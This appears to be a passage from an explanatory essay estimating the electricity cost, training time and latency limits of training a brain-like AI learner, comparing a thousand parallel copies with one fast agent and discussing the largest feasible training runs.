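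Cannell also estimated each option's power use. He put the thousand copies at one megawatt. He gave two figures for Kokotajlo's EfficientZero-9000 because he was unsure what Kokotajlo meant by ten thousand times as much energy. The machine would draw 100 kilowatts if its total power were 10,000 times the brain's 10 watts. It would draw 100 megawatts if it used 10,000 times as much energy as the brain for each computation and also did a thousand times as many per second. Kokotajlo wrote "per computation", so the larger figure fits his words better.

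Cannell priced the 100 megawatts at $5,000 per hour, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Elsewhere in the discussion, he budgeted $2,000 a year to power and cool a one-kilowatt agent, or 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. These two prices are a reasonable range for a data centre.

| Option | Power | Electricity for a month at 5 cents | Electricity for a month at 23 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies | 1 MW | $37,000 | $170,000 |
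| Fast agent, low estimate | 100 kW | $3,700 | $17,000 |
| Fast agent, high estimate | 100 MW | $3.7 million | $17 million |

At the high estimate, Cannell thought the fast agent might cost $10 million in total. Electricity at his price accounts for a little over a third of that, and he didn't itemize the rest.

For rented H100s, electricity costs much less than hardware. A GPU that draws one kilowatt uses 5 to 23 cents of electricity per hour, which is 2% to 10% of the $2.35 rent. This agrees with Kokotajlo's guess that energy is less than a tenth of the cost of computing. Electricity also costs much less than the hardware if you buy the chips. Spheron lists a single H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 without a server, while running it for four years would use $1,750 to $8,000 of electricity.

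The electricity cost of a lifetime of experience depends on how much energy each second of experience takes, whether one agent has all of it or a thousand share it. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $130,000 for a system that uses a thousand times as much energy as the brain, and $130 billion for one that uses a billion times as much. Cannell and Kokotajlo both thought a factor of a billion would rule a design out and a factor of a thousand would not.

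Cannell added that even the 100-megawatt machine would not be very different from the copies "unless the hardware cost is also proportionally more expensive". On H100s the hardware would be proportionally more expensive, because the fast agent needs 117 times as many chips as the copies. Renting those chips would cost more than $100 million even if the electricity were free.

### Byrnes's 140 days

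Byrnes instead estimated training time by scaling up a past run. He assumed AlphaStar used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. The lifetime anchor needs ten times as much computation, so he multiplied the time by ten and got 140 days. At that pace, the learner would get about 80 seconds of experience per real second.

Byrnes's estimate assumes that the brain-like algorithm is at least as easy to divide among chips as AlphaStar's was. He also considered a much more pessimistic starting point, based on a measure of how fast computers pass messages around a large network. By that measure, the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time, which suggests that training could take decades. But the measure assumes that nearly every message travels between chips, and Byrnes calculated that giving each chip one block of brain tissue to simulate would reduce that traffic about a thousandfold.

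The estimate of 140 days may be too low, because the stronger version of AlphaStar trained for 44 days. If the 10²³ FLOP figure is for that version, the same scaling gives 440 days, or about 26 seconds of experience per real second. A developer could shorten the training by using more or faster chips, if the algorithm allowed it.

Byrnes concluded that training time might plausibly add less than five years to a forecast, where "plausibly" meant a probability of more than 25%. Two thirty-year runs, one after the other, would fit into five years if copies and speed together gave a twelvefold speedup. At 440 days per run, two runs would take about two and a half years, half of the five-year limit.

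He also thought training could plausibly cost less than $10 million. Cotra had priced 10²⁴ FLOP at about that much in 2019. An H100 can do at most 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, the same computation now takes 139,000 GPU-hours and costs about $330,000. At a tenth of that speed, it would cost $3.3 million. The price depends far more on how much experience and computation the learner needs than on GPU rent. If it needs 10²⁸ FLOP, the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor, the bill is at least $3.3 billion.

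### The shortest possible training step

More GPUs can't make a step arbitrarily short. In each one, the training program works forwards through the network's layers to get the output and then backwards to get the gradient. In the simplified network that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse, this takes two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before. They measured how long an A100, an older Nvidia chip, takes to do a very small multiplication, and found a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds. Exchanging results between chips takes a few microseconds more. They use 9 microseconds for the two together, so:

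shortest step = 4 × number of layers × 9 microseconds

A network with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step, so a million steps take at least one hour. Adding more hardware of the same kind does not reduce that minimum.

| Training run | Number of steps | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| A lifetime of reading in batches of 180,000 tokens | 22,000 | 79 seconds |
| A million steps | 1 million | 1 hour |
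| 1,000 copies that update together after every time step | 5 million | 5 hours |
| One agent that updates after every time step | 5 billion | 208 days |

This limit would barely affect the copies, since five hours is a small part of their 11 days, but it would severely restrict the fast agent. A 100-layer agent that updates after every 200-millisecond time step can run at most about 56 times as fast as a person. If it updates rarely, it can skip most of the backward passes, but it still needs a forward pass through the layers before every action, which limits it to about 111 times human speed.

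Davies and colleagues reached several hundred times human speed in their models partly by assuming much faster communication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the delay might fall to 0.9 microseconds with technology similar to today's. Even then, the agent that updates after every time step would take 21 days to complete its lifetime, almost twice as long as the copies would take. To match them, it would need fewer layers, or it would have to update less often and give up part of its main advantage.

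### Limits on very large runs

For language models, the same delay limits how large a run can be. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and a common rule is 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then takes 20N/B training steps, where B is the batch size in tokens. If those steps have to fit into a fixed time:

largest N = training time × B / (80 × number of layers × delay)

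If training lasts three months, with a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest model that can be trained has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it takes about two billion steps and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same research, calls this limit the latency wall. Because computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, doubling the batch size or the training time raises the FLOP limit fourfold, and cutting the delay to a tenth raises it a hundredfold.

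Efficiency starts to fall well before that. Total computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, while a layer's work on one batch grows only roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. To train a larger model in the same three months, a developer therefore has to split each layer's work into smaller pieces across more GPUs. When an H100 multiplies 8-bit matrices with fewer than about 900 rows and columns, fetching the numbers takes longer than the arithmetic. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of three-month runs, the GPUs stop working efficiently at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

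This figure depends heavily on how fast the useful batch size grows with total computation C. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as C to the power 1/6, which they derive from the theory of McCandlish and colleagues, in which the noise scale rises as the loss falls. DeepSeek's measurements gave a power of about 1/3, though many of the models in that work had trained on more than the usually recommended amount of text.

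By the usual rule, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP trains a model of about 9 trillion parameters on 180 trillion tokens. If the batch grows with the power 1/6, it reaches 24 million tokens and the run takes 7.7 million steps. Each step has to take about one second for the run to finish in three months. If the batch grows with the power 1/3, it reaches 135 million tokens, and each of the 1.4 million steps can take almost six seconds. The developer can then use many more copies and doesn't have to divide each layer as finely.

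| Assumed growth in batch size | GPUs lose efficiency above |
|---|---|
| Computation to the power 1/6 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Amount of text to the power 0.47 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Computation to the power 0.33 | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Epoch AI calculated the middle row from measurements by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row rather optimistic. By contrast, the critical batch size levelled off at 17 million tokens in the OLMo experiments by Merrill and colleagues. If it stays there in larger runs, the 10²⁸ FLOP run would need 11 million steps of 0.7 seconds each.

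Developers may run out of money before they reach physical limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024, when an H100 cost about $3.50 an hour. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. That is 400 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used by the largest known run at the time. The compute used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold per year, and at that rate the increase would take closer to four years.

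None of this is a problem for a learner that needs only one lifetime of experience. Its training takes 10²⁴ FLOP, 20,000 times less than the run at which GPUs begin to lose efficiency. Cotra's median of 10²⁸ is just below that point. But if Cannell's network of 200 trillion connections needed 20 tokens per connection, as today's language models do, it would have to learn from the equivalent of 800,000 lifetimes. With batches of 4 million tokens, the delays alone would take six weeks, and training would cost trillions of dollars.

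### How long a training run is worth continuing

According to Epoch AI, training runs rarely last more than six months. Better chips and methods arrive during a long run, and no company wants to release a model that is already out of date. Hardware doesn't impose this limit, since engineers can work around chip failures. Given the limit, developers have increased training computation mostly by adding GPUs. The first transformer took 12 hours on eight GPUs in 2017. Llama 3.1 405B took about two months on roughly 16,000, which is about 120 times as long on 2,000 times as many chips.

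If six months is the practical limit, training on thirty years of experience requires a 60-fold speedup. If a thousand copies can replace a hundredfold speedup, the run would finish in less than four months. If they can replace only an elevenfold speedup, it would take two years and nine months, and a developer might do better to wait.

A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose progress divides the length of a run by k every year, but a run can't benefit from anything invented after it starts. If the run would take d years today, a developer who waits w years before starting finishes after:

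w + d/kʷ years

Waiting finishes the run sooner if the run would take more than 1/ln k years when started today, where ln is the natural logarithm. If better algorithms make computation three times as productive each year, as the later estimate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* implies, k is 3 and the threshold is 11 months. A developer who waits a year can then complete the 33-month run in 11 months, finishing ten months earlier than one who starts today. If the developer's supply of computation also grows 4.5-fold per year, and the run can make full use of it, the threshold falls to under five months, close to the six-month limit that Epoch AI observes.

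Waiting is less attractive because developers can sometimes upgrade a model partway through training, as OpenAI did with its Dota system. If a run already has more copies than it can use, it needs shorter steps to go faster, but Epoch AI notes that delays within and between chips have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of GPU performance. Waiting would help such a run mainly if someone found a learning method that needs fewer steps.
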